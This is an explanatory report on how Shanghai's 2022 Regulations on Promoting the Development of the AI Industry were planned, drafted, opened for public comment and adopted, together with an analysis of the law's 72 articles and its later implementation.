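# How Shanghai's 2022 Regulations on Promoting the Development of the AI Industry were drafted and passed

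## What a Shanghai local regulation is and how one is passed

Shanghai's Regulations on Promoting the Development of the AI Industry (上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例, hereafter the Regulations) are a local regulation (地方性法规), which in Chinese law is a binding act of a local legislature. The Standing Committee of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress, which legislates for the city between the congress's yearly sessions, adopted them on 22 September 2022, and they took effect on 1 October 2022. They are promotional legislation, which mainly directs government to support an activity and only secondarily prohibits or punishes anything.

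### Where a local regulation ranks

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015) largely determines who in China may make which kind of law, and which kind prevails in a conflict. *NPC 2023* (2023), NPC Observer's commentary on that year's session of the national legislature, describes the statute as having "semi-constitutional status". The National People's Congress amended the statute on 13 March 2023, half a year after Shanghai's vote, so the 2015 text governed the Regulations.

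Laws rank directly below the Constitution, and only the National People's Congress and its standing committee can pass them. The administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, rank next. Local regulations rank below both, but above the rules (规章) issued by local governments at the same or a lower level. A Shanghai local regulation therefore overrides a rule of the Shanghai government but is overridden by any administrative regulation of the State Council.

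Ministries also issue rules, which have no fixed rank relative to local regulations. When the two conflict and it is unclear which applies, the State Council gives an opinion. It can decide on its own that the local regulation applies, but if it favours the ministry's rule, it must ask the standing committee of the National People's Congress to decide.

The Shanghai government could have regulated AI only in part by issuing its own rule without the legislature. Under the Shanghai Municipal People's Government's *上海市人民政府规章制定程序规定* (2018), which sets the city's procedure for making such rules, a rule may deal with specific matters of city administration, or serve as a stopgap where a local regulation is due but conditions are not ripe. Under the Legislation Law, a government that wants to keep a stopgap's measures in force after two years must ask the local legislature for a regulation. A government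 rule also cannot reduce anyone's rights or add to anyone's duties without a basis in a higher act, which can be a local regulation.

### Why Shanghai legislates like a province

Shanghai is one of China's four municipalities directly under the central government (直辖市), which rank at the same level as provinces. The National People's Congress's Legislation Law allows the congresses and standing committees of both provinces and these municipalities to make local regulations that suit local conditions, provided the regulations do not contravene the Constitution, a law or an administrative regulation.

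Ordinary large cities have much less. As Zhang (2015), in *Amended law signals wider legal reform*, reported for China Daily, the 2015 amendment raised the number of cities with legislative power from 49 to 282 but narrowed the subjects they could touch. Those subjects are urban and rural development and administration, environmental protection, the protection of historical culture, and similar matters. A regulation from such a city also needs the approval of the provincial standing committee, which has four months to check its legality. Neither restriction applies to Shanghai. (Cities with a special economic zone, Shenzhen among them, hold a separate power that the national legislature has delegated to them.)

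A provincial-level legislature can pass regulations that spell out how a national law applies locally or that govern local affairs. It can also pass them on subjects that no national law or administrative regulation yet covers, which is how a city can legislate on a new technology before the national government does. Once a national act on the subject takes effect, any local provision that contradicts it is void, and the local legislature must amend or repeal it.

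Article 1 of Shanghai's AI regulation does not show which of these grounds the city relied on. In the official English text, the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2022), it refers only to "the relevant laws and administrative rules" and to the city's circumstances. The quoted phrase is a stock formula. The Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *上海市推进国际金融中心建设条例* (2024), the city's regulation on its role as an international financial centre, opens in much the same way.

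Only a national law can deal with crimes and punishments, restrictions of personal freedom, the kinds and rates of tax, the expropriation of private property, the basic rules of civil law, finance and foreign trade, or litigation and arbitration. Shanghai therefore could not have created an AI offence or an AI tax. Article 31 of the Regulations reflects this limit by letting companies claim an extra tax deduction for AI research costs only "according to the provisions of the State".

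The Standing Committee's power is also limited within Shanghai, because regulations on "especially important matters" of a province or municipality need a vote of the full congress, which meets once a year. Shanghai had the Standing Committee, not the full congress, vote on the AI regulations.

### Before the Standing Committee meets

The Legislation Law leaves the procedure for local regulations to each local congress. The Shanghai Municipal People's Congress sets out its procedure in the *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on the Formulation of Local Rules and Regulations* (2023), or formulation rules. The city amended these rules in April 2023, and some details may differ from the November 2015 version that was in force in 2022.

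The 2024 revision of Shanghai's 2009 financial centre regulation illustrates the steps well because the city published the draft, the explanatory statement and the committee reports. It differs from the AI bill in that the next Standing Committee handled it, under the newer rules, and it rewrote an existing regulation rather than creating a new one.

A bill normally starts as an item in the Standing Committee's yearly legislative plan. The committee's legislative staff compile the plan, and the Chairperson's Meeting, the steering body that also sets the agenda of each session, approves it for publication. Items are either "formal" or "preparatory", and a preparatory item can move up during the year. In late October 2015, for example, the Chairperson's Meeting promoted a regulation on Shanghai's international shipping centre to a formal item, the third promotion that year, with a draft due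 before the Standing Committee by the end of December (Zhu and Feng 2015).

The financial centre revision was a formal item. The city's financial administration bureau set up a drafting group and wrote the first version. In April 2024 the Justice Bureau, working with the drafters, consulted central financial regulators, city departments, district governments, the courts, financial institutions, trade associations and think tanks. The congress's Finance and Economic Committee and the Legislative Affairs Commission, the Standing Committee's working body for legislation, also commented on its structure and main clauses at this stage. The formulation rules require drafters to involve the congress early, so the people who later review a bill have already helped to shape it. This may be part of why the formal readings tend to look calm.

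The Communist Party is also involved in the process. According to the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress, the city's Party secretary, Chen Jining, studied the revision and gave instructions on it, but the published papers do not describe them. The Shanghai Municipal People's Government's 2026 legislative plan, *上海市人民政府2026年度立法工作计划*, calls for strictly following the practice of reporting major legislative matters to the municipal Party committee.

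Next the municipal government has to approve the draft at its executive meeting and submit it. The Shanghai Municipal People's Government's *上海市人民政府关于提请审议《上海市推进国际金融中心建设条例(修订草案)》的议案* (2024), for example, is a one-sentence letter dated 19 June 2024, with a draft of 64 articles and an explanatory statement attached. The formulation rules require such a statement to cover the basis, necessity, feasibility and main contents of the bill, and how the drafters resolved any important disagreements. The 2024 statement lists at length whom the drafters consulted but mentions no disagreements.

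A specialised committee of the congress then examines whether the bill is necessary, lawful and workable. The Finance and Economic Committee examined the financial centre bill, found the draft fairly mature overall and recommended it for deliberation. It also asked for a more ambitious statement of the city's goal, a clause on risk assessment and stress tests for financial innovation, and another on using big data and AI in supervision.

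The committee reported that it had received the government's bill before it met on 14 June, but the government's letter is dated 19 June. The committee may have worked from an advance copy. The letter came only 13 days before the first reading on 2 July, although under the formulation rules a bill should be delivered 30 days before the session. Under the same rules, late bills "generally" stay off the agenda, so exceptions are evidently possible.

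### Readings, comment and vote

A reading is the deliberation of a bill at one meeting of the Standing Committee. National bills normally have three readings, while Shanghai bills normally have two and are voted on at a meeting after the second reading. The Shanghai Municipal People's Congress also allows shorter procedures, each of which requires a decision by the Chairperson's Meeting.

| Route | When it is open | Meetings needed |
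|---|---|---|
| Two readings, vote at the following meeting | Normal case | Three |
| Two readings, vote at the second meeting | Members nearly agree | Two |
| One reading, vote at the following meeting | Members nearly agree | Two |
| One reading, vote at the same meeting | Members nearly agree on a narrow bill or partial amendment, or the matter is urgent | One |

The Standing Committee can also add readings for a bill of broad public concern. Under its rules of procedure, published in English by the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress (2024), it meets at least once every two months. The normal route can therefore take about four months from first reading to vote, and a two-meeting route about two. (The Standing Committee last amended these rules of procedure on 22 September 2022, at the same session that passed the AI Regulations.)

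At the first reading, the sponsor presents the bill to the full Standing Committee and the specialised committee reports its opinion. Members then discuss in groups whether the city needs the regulation and what is wrong with the draft. For example, at the 14th meeting on 2 July 2024, the head of the financial administration bureau presented the financial centre bill on behalf of the municipal government. In a plenary debate, a member's first speech may last eight minutes, with five more if the chair agrees.

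After that meeting, the draft goes out for public comment for at least 15 days, unless the Chairperson's Meeting decides against publication. It comes with a note on its background and main provisions. A typical one, the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *关于《上海市优化营商环境条例修正案(草案)》征求意见有关事项的说明*, explains why the city wanted to amend its business-environment regulation again and goes through the draft's nine articles by theme. Meanwhile, the Legislative Affairs Commission collects opinions through its own channels. For the financial centre bill, it held meetings with regulators, financial firms and academics, and wrote to the district congresses and the "grassroots legislative contact points", local bodies through which the Standing Committee gathers views on drafts.

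The Law Committee, a committee of the congress that is separate from the Legislative Affairs Commission and its staff, revises the draft based on comments from all sides and reports what it changed and why. It met on the financial centre bill on 26 July. Its most visible addition was a new article linking the financial centre to Shanghai's trade and shipping centres, which some Standing Committee members had asked for. The adopted text also calls for stronger use of technology in supervision, as the Finance and Economic Committee wanted, but it does not include the clause on stress tests that the committee also wanted.

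The public's influence is hard to trace. The Law Committee's report attributes every change it explains to members of the Standing Committee or to the Finance and Economic Committee, and none to a public comment. Comments may still have mattered, for instance by prompting a member to raise a point, but the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress published nothing in the bill's file that shows this.

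The second reading began on 19 August 2024, at the 15th meeting, when the Law Committee presented its report. Members had only drafting points left, and the Law Committee met again on 20 August to deal with them. On 22 August it put forward the text for a vote, and the Standing Committee adopted it the same day, 64 days after the government's letter. This was the second route in the table, with two readings and a vote at the second meeting.

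To pass, a bill needs votes from more than half of all Standing Committee members, not just those present, so an abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against. Members vote by secret electronic ballot, or by a show of hands if they meet by video. Five or more members can propose a last change in writing until four hours before the voting session opens. If the Chairperson's Meeting allows the proposal to go to a vote, the Standing Committee votes on it before voting on the bill.

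The Standing Committee then promulgates the regulation by public announcement. For the financial centre revision, the announcement came on the day of the vote and set 1 October 2024 as the effective date. The version in the Standing Committee's gazette is authoritative. The formulation rules also require prompt publication of the explanatory statement and the report on the deliberations, so there should be a public record of how an adopted bill was passed.

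Within 30 days, the regulation goes to the State Council and the standing committee of the National People's Congress in Beijing for the record. It does not need their approval and can take effect before they review it. But the national standing committee can revoke a local regulation that conflicts with the Constitution, a law or an administrative regulation, and any company or citizen can suggest a review in writing. Shanghai's full congress has broader power over regulations passed by its own Standing Committee, and can change or revoke any it finds inappropriate.

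## From the legislative plan to the end of public comment

### Why Shanghai wanted a law

Shanghai treats AI as one of its three leading industries (先导产业); the other two are integrated circuits and biomedicine (Asia News Network, *Shanghai regulation to help boost AI*, 2022). The AI industry was growing fast before the city had a law for it. A Minhang district paper on the Maqiao AI zone, which mentions the September vote, puts the industry's size at 134 billion yuan in 2018 and 267.7 billion in a later, unspecified year. The workforce grew from 100,000 in 2018 to 180,000 in 2021, according to Wu Jincheng, director of the Economy and Informatization Commission, the city department in charge of the AI industry (Jin, *Shanghai Is Emerging as New AI Tech Hub, Official Says*, 2022).

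On 27 December 2021 the commission issued a five-year plan for the industry, the *上海市人工智能产业发展“十四五”规划* (2021). The plan counted 1,149 key AI firms in the city at the end of 2020. It aimed for an industry of 400 billion yuan and 300,000 skilled workers by 2025, with output growing at least 12% a year. If the 267.7 billion figure is for 2021, the industry had been growing by about 26% a year, so the planners were allowing for a marked slowdown. (The comparison is rough, because the 2025 target covers only firms above an official size threshold.)

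Shanghai could already support AI companies without a new law. It had been issuing AI policy papers since 2017 and had set up a leading group for the industry and an investment fund.

The commission's plan lists four bottlenecks: too few original research results, AI applications that rarely get beyond single trials, inadequate rules, and a shortage of top talent. On rules, it explains that the laws, standards and supervision needed for AI's "healthy development" were incomplete. To fix this, the commission calls for "agile governance", including local AI legislation and supervision through pilots and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under supervision with some rules relaxed. By 2025 the city was to have the beginnings of a system of laws, standards and supervision for AI.

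The idea of legislating predated the plan. The commission's review of 2016 to 2020 lists "exploring" local AI legislation among the city's activities, but doesn't describe what that involved.

The commission also wanted Shanghai to contribute to AI governance worldwide and to offer a "Shanghai solution" for governing AI that other places could copy. A local regulation that came before any national law would serve these aims well.

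### The legislative plan of February 2022

Seven weeks later, on 16 February 2022, Lu Weidong, director of the Shanghai Justice Bureau, presented the municipal government's legislative plan for the year at a news conference. The plan included the AI law. Lu's reason for including it was that it would help Shanghai become a centre of scientific and technological innovation with global influence (Cao, 2022, *Shanghai unveils new legislation plan*). *Artificial intelligence on the agenda of local legislation* (Information Office of Shanghai Municipality, 2022) also cited AI's place among the leading industries in the city's general five-year plan. Neither account mentions the shortage of rules that the Economy and Informatization Commission had complained of in December.

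The city's two reasons for the law called for somewhat different provisions. Filling gaps in supervision means putting duties on companies, while building an innovation centre mostly means putting duties on government departments. In *人工智能“上海高地”如何筑就*, an opinion piece published in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily eight days after the news conference, Ding (2022) argued that the city had to balance industrial innovation and risk prevention in a way all sides could accept. He warned against both the abuse of AI and excessive caution that would slow the industry down. He wanted companies, research institutes and the public to share in governing AI with the government.

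Press accounts differ on the size of the legislative plan. Cao gives 66 laws and regulations, while China Banking News counts 33 "official items", including the AI regulation. Neither outlet explains its count, but the 66 may include preparatory items that the 33 leaves out, in which case the AI bill was a formal item from the start.

Being in the plan did not guarantee a vote that year. China Banking News also lists a regulation on Shanghai's role as an international financial centre, but the Standing Committee did not give the revision of that regulation a first reading until July 2024. The rural revitalisation item on the same list passed in August 2022.

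In the meantime, the Covid-19 outbreak of spring 2022 shut down much of the city's business. Xinmin Evening News reported on 27 August 2022 that Shanghai's general public budget revenue in the first half of the year was 19.8% lower than a year earlier, partly because of large tax refunds. There is no direct evidence that the slump sped up the AI bill, though a bill to promote a growing industry suited a city in that position.

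### The drafter and the first reading

Few public records show how the plan became a bill. The government's letter, the explanatory statement and the specialised committee's report on the AI bill have not been found, so the drafter, the date of government approval and the date of the first reading are unconfirmed.

The Economy and Informatization Commission is the most likely drafter, because it had called for the legislation in its own plan and would have to carry out the law. The financial centre revision followed the same pattern. Jin reported that on 26 August 2022 Wu told journalists that Shanghai was drafting China's first provincial-level law to promote AI development. His statement doesn't establish that the commission wrote the bill, because "Shanghai" could mean his commission, the Justice Bureau or the legislature, and a department head may announce a bill that another office wrote.

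The date of the first reading is easier to narrow down. The Standing Committee met roughly once a month that summer, twice as often as its rules require. The Shanghai Municipal People's Congress (2022) dates a decision of the 42nd meeting to 21 July, and the vote on the AI regulations took place at the 44th.

| Meeting | Known dates in 2022 | Among the items adopted | Stage of the AI bill |
|---|---|---|---|
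| 42nd | 21 July | Decision on supervising the city's economic work | Unknown |
| 43rd | 25–27 August | Regulation on rural revitalisation; provisions on trade in cultural relics and art in Pudong | Probably first reading, unconfirmed |
| 44th | 22 September | The AI Regulations | Vote |

The first reading most likely took place in August. Shanghai normally publishes a draft after its first reading, and the AI draft was out by 2 September, six days after the 43rd meeting closed. If the first reading had been in July, the draft would have gone unpublished for about six weeks. A September first reading is also unlikely, because the legislature itself had already released the text by then.

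Newspaper coverage of the August meeting does not show whether the AI bill had its first reading there. The inside-page part of Wenhui Daily's report of 28 August 2022 lists the meeting's votes, including those on the two regulations in the table, the city's 2021 accounts and several appointments. The AI bill is not among them, but a bill at its first reading would not have come to a vote anyway. Xinmin Evening News covered the budget and audit reports that officials gave on 25 August and the rural revitalisation vote two days later, also without mentioning AI. If the bill did have its first reading that week, Wu was talking to journalists about it while the Standing Committee was in session.

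Even if an August reading were confirmed, it would not show exactly when the government approved the bill. The usual 30 days' notice would suggest late July, but bills submitted with less notice are sometimes accepted, so the government could also have approved it well into August.

An August reading leaves only two meetings between the bill's introduction and its adoption, so the Standing Committee must have used one of its shortened procedures for bills on which members nearly agree.

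### Twelve or thirteen days for comment

MLex, a regulatory news service, published the notice *China's Shanghai issues draft measures for public consultation to boost AI industry* (2022) on the afternoon of 2 September, Shanghai time. According to the notice, the legislature released the draft and would accept comments through 13 September.

The notice does not give the day the draft came out. Xinmin Evening News (2022) reports that the comment period opened during Shanghai's annual World AI Conference, which ran from 1 to 3 September that year. Together, the two accounts mean that the draft appeared on 1 or 2 September and that the public had 12 or 13 days to comment, counting the first and last days.

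The timing was probably deliberate. Wu had told journalists that the city used earlier conferences to issue important AI policies, and this one brought to Shanghai many of the people likely to be interested in the bill. Xinmin Evening News reported on 26 August 2022 that more than 400 representatives of companies and industry bodies were expected, and that forums would cover law and ethics as well as technology.

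The comment period was short. The Mid-Autumn Festival holiday took up 10 to 12 September, leaving seven or eight working days. If the 15-day minimum in Shanghai's current formulation rules already applied in 2022, either the legislature published the draft by 30 August, before the conference opened, or the comment period was shorter than the rules required. For national bills, the Legislation Law usually requires at least 30 days.

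### The meeting in Yangpu

The legislature took comments in person as well as in writing. On 8 September, officials and companies met in Yangpu, a district in the north-east of the city, to discuss the draft. Sun Yun's column about the meeting, published in Xinmin Evening News the next day, is the only detailed account of anyone outside the legislature commenting on the bill.

The meeting took place in Xinjiangwancheng subdistrict, one of the city's grassroots legislative contact points. Contact points like this subdistrict, which belongs to the lowest tier of city administration, can bring together people who would never look for a draft on the legislature's website. Xinjiangwancheng is the only "double contact point" (双联系点) in Yangpu, serving both the municipal government and the Standing Committee.

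The venue was the district's innovation base for AI and big data, in a science park with nearly 40 companies in those fields. The organisers invited "relevant departments" and representatives of AI companies. Sun does not name them or say how many there were, and mentions no attendee representing consumers, workers or other people on whom companies use AI.

According to Sun, the companies cared most about what the law would do for their industry, and two of their requests were quite specific.

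The first concerned patents. The draft supported bringing AI patent applications into the city's fast-track service, which speeds up patent examination and the confirmation of patent rights. A company representative wanted the fast track to cover every patent of the AI industry, including patents on other technologies that serve the industry or help it grow. This would have widened the clause a great deal, since one could easily argue that a data centre's cooling system, for instance, serves the AI industry. As more patents qualify for a fast track, each gains less from it, unless the patent office also gets more examiners.

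The second request was for a new clause to encourage private companies to help build the AI industry, or to support them through policy. The aim was to make it easier for business parks to give their tenants subsidies and tax rebates. A local regulation cannot change tax rates, so the clause could at most have given the parks a firmer basis for returning money to tenants. The request also suggests that some companies did not assume a law promoting the AI industry would benefit private firms as much as state-owned ones, although Sun reports no such complaint.

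Sun also found that the companies and the officials both wanted governance to keep pace with development. The column's example is data protection, which matters for users' privacy and was also a concern for the companies. Sun reports no proposal from the meeting to tighten or loosen a particular duty. This may reflect the column's own argument, since its headline calls for development and governance to advance together. The draft may also have contained few duties for companies to object to.

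### What so short a period allows

The Yangpu requests are typical of what people can produce in a week. The companies broadly liked the draft, and in each request they asked for one clause to go further. A company with an in-house lawyer can write such a request in an afternoon. It is much harder within a week for a trade association to poll its members and agree on a position, or for researchers to work out how a new form of supervision would operate in practice. Foreign companies also had to work from the Chinese text, which MLex summarized for its readers in one paragraph of English.

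The short comment period did less damage than it would have for a law full of prohibitions. The bill was promotional legislation, and a company that overlooks a clause in such a law will more often miss a benefit than incur a fine. The city had also announced the bill in February, so it did not come as a surprise. The drafters may have consulted companies before the first reading, as the drafters of the financial centre revision did, but this cannot be confirmed without the explanatory statement. These points apply less to people outside the industry, who had no subsidies to gain from the law. Their interest lay in the parts on ethics and supervision, and a useful comment on those takes more than a few days to prepare.

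The time for using the comments was shorter still. The Shanghai Municipal People's Congress dates the adoption to 22 September, nine days after the deadline. In those nine days the legislative staff had to sort the last comments, and the Law Committee had to settle any changes that came out of them. In 2024, by comparison, 24 days passed between the Law Committee's first meeting on the financial centre bill and the second reading. Shenzhen took far longer over its own AI regulation: comments on its draft closed on 30 July 2021, according to DataGuidance (2021), and the city's legislature adopted the text 13 months later, on 30 August 2022. (An English translation is available as CSET's *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen*.)

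Nine days is enough time to adjust wording and add a clause or two, but hardly enough to rethink a chapter. Outside observers do not seem to have expected changes that large. Sun's column described the regulation as about to come out (即将出台) on 9 September, when the public still had four days to comment.

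## The vote, the adopted text and what changed from the draft

### The vote on 22 September

The Standing Committee of the 15th Shanghai Municipal People's Congress adopted the Regulations at its 44th meeting on the morning of 22 September 2022. Yao (2022) reported the vote in that day's Xinmin Evening News, and Xinhua's *Shanghai municipal legislature rolls out regulation to promote AI industry development* (2022) followed a day later. Neither gives the vote count, and none has turned up elsewhere.

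Neither report mentions a second reading. If the first reading took place in August, members may have held a second in September before voting, or voted without one. Shanghai's rules allow both.

More is known about another bill passed the same morning, a thorough revision of the city's regulation on urban appearance and sanitation. Kankanews (2022) reports that during deliberation several members asked for clauses on the opening hours of public toilets, and that the final text includes them. Press reports on the AI vote don't mention any comparable requests or changes. The sanitation law also got most of the attention. Yao covered both laws on the same newspaper page and gave far more space to night-market stalls, shop signs and toilets than to AI.

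Yao's short article on the AI law is almost entirely about safety. It opens with national security, then covers the duties of a new ethics committee and six kinds of prohibited conduct. According to the headline, AI development must respect "bottom lines".

Yan Rui, head of the Legislative Affairs Commission, said the law "places emphasis on industry innovation and guidance for future development" (Wang 2022, *Shanghai heads for AI high ground*). According to Yan, the law was meant to combine an effective market with good governance so that various incentives would support the industry's growth. Yan also called it Shanghai's second local regulation on the digital economy and expected it to support the city's digital transformation. China Daily published the article on 3 October, but an earlier version from 24 September dates the experts' comments to the day after the vote.

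Yan's description fits most of the law better, because the provisions Yao reported come from a seven-article chapter of a 72-article law.

### Publication and entry into force

The Standing Committee's announcement of the law is dated the day of the vote, but the full text seems to have reached the public a few days later. A city government website for businesses lists the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Shanghai Regulations on Promoting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022) with a release date of 27 September and names the congress as its source. The congress may have posted the text earlier on its own site. Yao reproduced the list of prohibited conduct nearly word for word on the day of the vote, so journalists had at least part of the text by then.

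The Regulations took effect on 1 October, nine days after the vote and four days after their release on the business website. That is quick even for Shanghai. The sanitation regulation passed the same morning took effect on 1 December, and the city's 2024 financial centre regulation took effect 40 days after the vote. A short wait does little harm when a law mostly offers support, but it is harder to justify for the few articles that put duties on companies, since 1 October was also the first day of the National Day holiday.

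AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, mislabels these dates. The entry for AGORA's *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the AI Industry* (2022) reads "Proposed 2022-09-22 | Enacted 2022-10-01", but the law was adopted on 22 September and took effect on 1 October. A reader relying on these labels would conclude that Shanghai passed the law in nine days, and would miss the legislative plan, the published draft and the comment period. CSET's *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022), an English translation from a Georgetown University research centre, labels both dates correctly.

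### What the law contains

The 72 articles fall into six chapters:

| Chapter | Subject | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General provisions | 1–12 |
| 2 | Computing power, algorithms, data and research | 13–26 |
| 3 | Development of the industry | 27–45 |
| 4 | Uses of AI in the economy, daily life and city government | 46–63 |
| 5 | Governance and security | 64–70 |
| 6 | Supplementary provisions | 71–72 |

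Article 2 defines AI as the theories, methods, technologies and application systems that use computers or computer-controlled machines to simulate and extend human intelligence, perceive the environment, acquire knowledge and use it to get the best results. Article 71 links this definition to the technologies in the State Council's national AI development plan, including machine learning, computer vision, natural language processing and virtual reality.

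Under Article 2, the AI industry includes the makers of key components, software and smart devices, as well as related industries that grow because people use AI in the economy, daily life or city government. By that wording, a logistics company that sorts parcels with AI could be part of it.

A definition this broad makes the industry hard to measure. Wang, citing Xinhua, reports that Shanghai had 230,000 AI professionals in 2021, but the director of the Economy and Informatization Commission had put the number at 180,000 for the same year only a month before the vote. Wang also puts the 2021 output of the larger AI companies at 305.68 billion yuan, so the 267.7 billion that Minhang district published is probably for another year or measures something else. Article 38 of the Regulations requires the city's statistics department to determine, with the Economy and Informatization Commission,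 which businesses count as AI.

Article 6 divides the work among city departments. The Economy and Informatization Commission is in charge of the industry and must plan, coordinate and promote its development. The development and reform department coordinates major projects and infrastructure, and the science department supports basic research and key technologies. The cyberspace administration handles network security and online content, and the market regulator handles standards, testing and product quality.

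The main job of the department with the widest responsibility for AI is therefore to make the industry grow. This matters because Article 65 requires high-risk AI products to go through a compliance review but doesn't name the department that would carry it out.

### How the draft compares with the adopted text

The full draft has not been found, so any comparison has to rely on press reports of it. The two useful ones are MLex's one-paragraph summary and Sun Yun's Xinmin Evening News column on the Yangpu meeting. The adopted text comes from the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress.

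| Point | Draft, as reported | Adopted text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast patent review | Support for including AI patent applications | Article 35 supports including relevant applications in the AI field, under state and city rules | Kept, probably reworded |
| Support for private firms | Apparently no clause | No clause names private firms | Not added |
| Pudong pilots | Connected vehicles; medical devices and drugs; drones and unmanned ships | Article 50 has the same fields | Kept |
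| Regulatory sandbox | City will explore one | Article 65 has the same commitment | Kept |
| Ethics committee | City will set one up | Article 66 sets one up and gives it six duties | Kept; duties in the draft unknown |
| Lists of minor infractions exempt from penalty | Not mentioned | Article 65 allows them | In the law; unclear whether new |

The patent clause is the only one of these for which both the draft and adopted wordings survive. Sun quotes the draft as supporting the inclusion of "AI patent applications" (人工智能专利申请) in the fast-track service. Article 35 has "relevant patent applications in the AI field" (人工智能领域相关专利申请). A company at the Yangpu meeting had asked for the fast track to cover patents on any technology that serves the AI industry. The new wording could be a small step in that direction, though it falls well short of the request. "Relevant" might even narrow the clause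 by letting officials decide which AI patents qualify. Article 35 also makes the support subject to national and city rules, but the draft may have done so too, in a part that Sun didn't quote.

Private companies did not get the clause they wanted, and the Chinese text never uses the term for private enterprises (民营企业). The Shanghai Municipal People's Congress's official English translation somewhat obscures this. In Article 33, under which the city guides 社会资本 into AI, it translates the term as "private capital". The term literally means "social capital" and refers to money from outside the government's budget, which need not come from private owners. The same article expressly encourages state-owned capital to invest in AI.

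The law provides for smaller companies to have access to public computing power (Article 13) and fair use of public data (Article 18), and for start-ups to receive money (Article 33). Article 30 encourages AI business parks to offer their tenants rent reductions and help with financing, which partly meets the Yangpu companies' wish for subsidies. It is unknown whether Article 30 was already in the draft.

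The Pudong clause seems unchanged from the draft. MLex's summary lists "adjunctive medications", or drugs taken alongside a main treatment, while Article 50 lists AI-assisted drug research and development. The difference is more likely a mistranslation than a change of policy, since the other fields in the article match those in the summary. Under Article 50, Pudong must also explore ways of valuing AI assets such as algorithms and data sets. MLex does not mention this, perhaps only for lack of space.

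The law commits the city government only to "explore" the sandbox, which is no more than MLex reported of the draft. Article 65 sorts AI products by risk. High-risk products go on a list and need a compliance review. For other products, companies disclose information in advance and the authorities step in afterwards if necessary. The article leaves the procedures to the municipal government and does not define high risk, so a company reading the law in October 2022 could not have told which group its product belonged to.

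Under Article 66, the ethics committee's experts draw up ethical guidelines, guide research on AI ethics, encourage companies to set up their own safeguards, assess the risks of AI in areas such as health and public safety, advise government departments and educate the public. They have no power to stop a product or punish a company. MLex reported that the draft would also strengthen ethics rules for AI developers, which may refer to the prohibitions in Article 67.

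Article 65 allows city departments to list minor illegal acts for which they will not impose administrative penalties, and to use criticism, guidance and talks instead. The evidence is too weak to conclude that this clause was a late addition. Wang presents the lists as a highlight of the law and neither account of the draft mentions them, but MLex compressed dozens of articles into one paragraph, and Sun wrote about what companies said at one meeting. Weng Guanxing, a Shanghai lawyer whom Wang interviewed, defended the clause by arguing that research is a process of making mistakes. That is a fair argument for laboratories, but the clause covers minor violations throughout the development of the AI industry, including companies' ordinary business operations.

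Two further differences could be real changes. Sun reports that chapter two of the draft defined data, algorithms and computing power as the three basic elements of AI. Chapter two of the law covers all three but contains no such definition. Either the legislature dropped the definition, or Sun was paraphrasing the chapter's layout. MLex lists the priority industries in the same order as Articles 40 to 44, from chips, software frameworks and robots to connected vehicles, drones and unmanned ships, but the list omits AI medical devices, the subject of Article 45. MLex mentions medical devices in its next sentence, on Pudong, so it may simply have left them out of the list.

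Every main feature of the draft that the press reported is in the law in some form, as one would expect after so little time for revision. But press reports focus on a bill's main features, which are the parts least likely to change at the last minute, so they would not show whether the legislature rewrote a dozen minor clauses in September.

### Duties, powers and encouragements

Yan described the law as aiming to promote the industry. Its practical effect depends on its verbs. In the Chinese text, *yingdang* (应当, "shall") marks a duty and *keyi* (可以, "may") a power, while in many other clauses the city only "encourages" (鼓励), "supports" (支持) or "explores" (探索) something.

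English translations blur these differences. The Chinese text of Article 13 states that "this city encourages" companies to help build computing infrastructure. The official translation uses "shall encourage", which makes a statement of policy look like an obligation. AGORA's English text makes a worse error in Article 30, using "shall" where the Chinese text only allows city departments to evaluate how intelligent the AI parks are.

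Most of the duties fall on government. Under Article 5, the municipal government must organise a development plan for the AI industry and include it in the city's general economic plan. The Economy and Informatization Commission must write rules for supplying public computing power (Article 13) and keep a list of model AI applications (Article 46). The science department must create a special AI programme within the city's major research projects (Article 24). These obligations are loose, because the law names no sums of money and sets no deadline for any of these tasks.

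The powers let officials help AI companies in ways they might otherwise hesitate to. Districts may add their own money to a city grant (Article 31). For important AI projects, departments may make allowances on land use, building height and floor area, within the existing rules (Article 32). Government buyers may, with approval, purchase innovative products without an open tender even when the price is high enough to require one (Article 47). The lists of minor infractions are another such power. These powers can help a company more than a duty on government to "strengthen support", because each removes a specific obstacle, but no company can insist that an official use them.

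Much of the rest of the text encourages voluntary action, such as banks lending to AI companies, insurers designing policies for them and universities opening AI departments. Some of these clauses cover matters that a stricter law would make mandatory. Article 16, for example, encourages but does not require those responsible for algorithms that affect the public interest to send evaluation reports to the authorities and explain in plain terms how the algorithms work.

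Companies have some duties, nearly all of them in chapter five. Article 67 prohibits AI products and services that endanger national security or users' safety, invade privacy, or discriminate by ethnicity, sex, age, occupation or religion, among other grounds. It also prohibits using algorithms for price discrimination, consumer fraud or unfair competition. Providers of biometric identification need secure technology and a system for managing their algorithms (Article 68). Employers who use AI to recruit, promote or supervise staff may not set discriminatory conditions (Article 69). Anyone who offers automated public services must consider the needs of groups such as elderly and disabled people, and provide alternatives where necessary (Article 70).

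The Regulations are promotional legislation and contain no fines for breaking any of these rules. They mention administrative penalties only in a clause of Article 65 that lets departments waive them. A company that violates Article 67 could still be punished under other laws, and parts of the article explicitly rely on those laws. For example, the article's prohibition on deep synthesis, the technology behind deepfakes, covers only what the state already prohibits.

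### Use and amendment since 2022

The Article 46 duty to produce a list of model AI applications has a clear record of implementation. On 20 December 2023, the office of the Economy and Informatization Commission issued *上海人工智能示范应用清单（2023）* (2023), which lists 21 applications. Its first sentence gives implementing the Regulations as a purpose.

The commission sorted the applications by maturity. Three are at the frontier: industry uses of large AI models, robots that learn from their surroundings, and AI for scientific research. Fifteen are uses that companies had already put into practice and could expand, such as finding defects in factory products, helping doctors read medical scans and warning of dangerous crowds. The other three combine several technologies at large sites, namely transport hubs, exhibition centres and landmark scenic areas.

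Large models come first on the list, although the Regulations never mention them. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the law took effect, and by the end of 2023 large models dominated the field. The city could respond without amending the law because the applications are named in a separate list, which the commission must update regularly.

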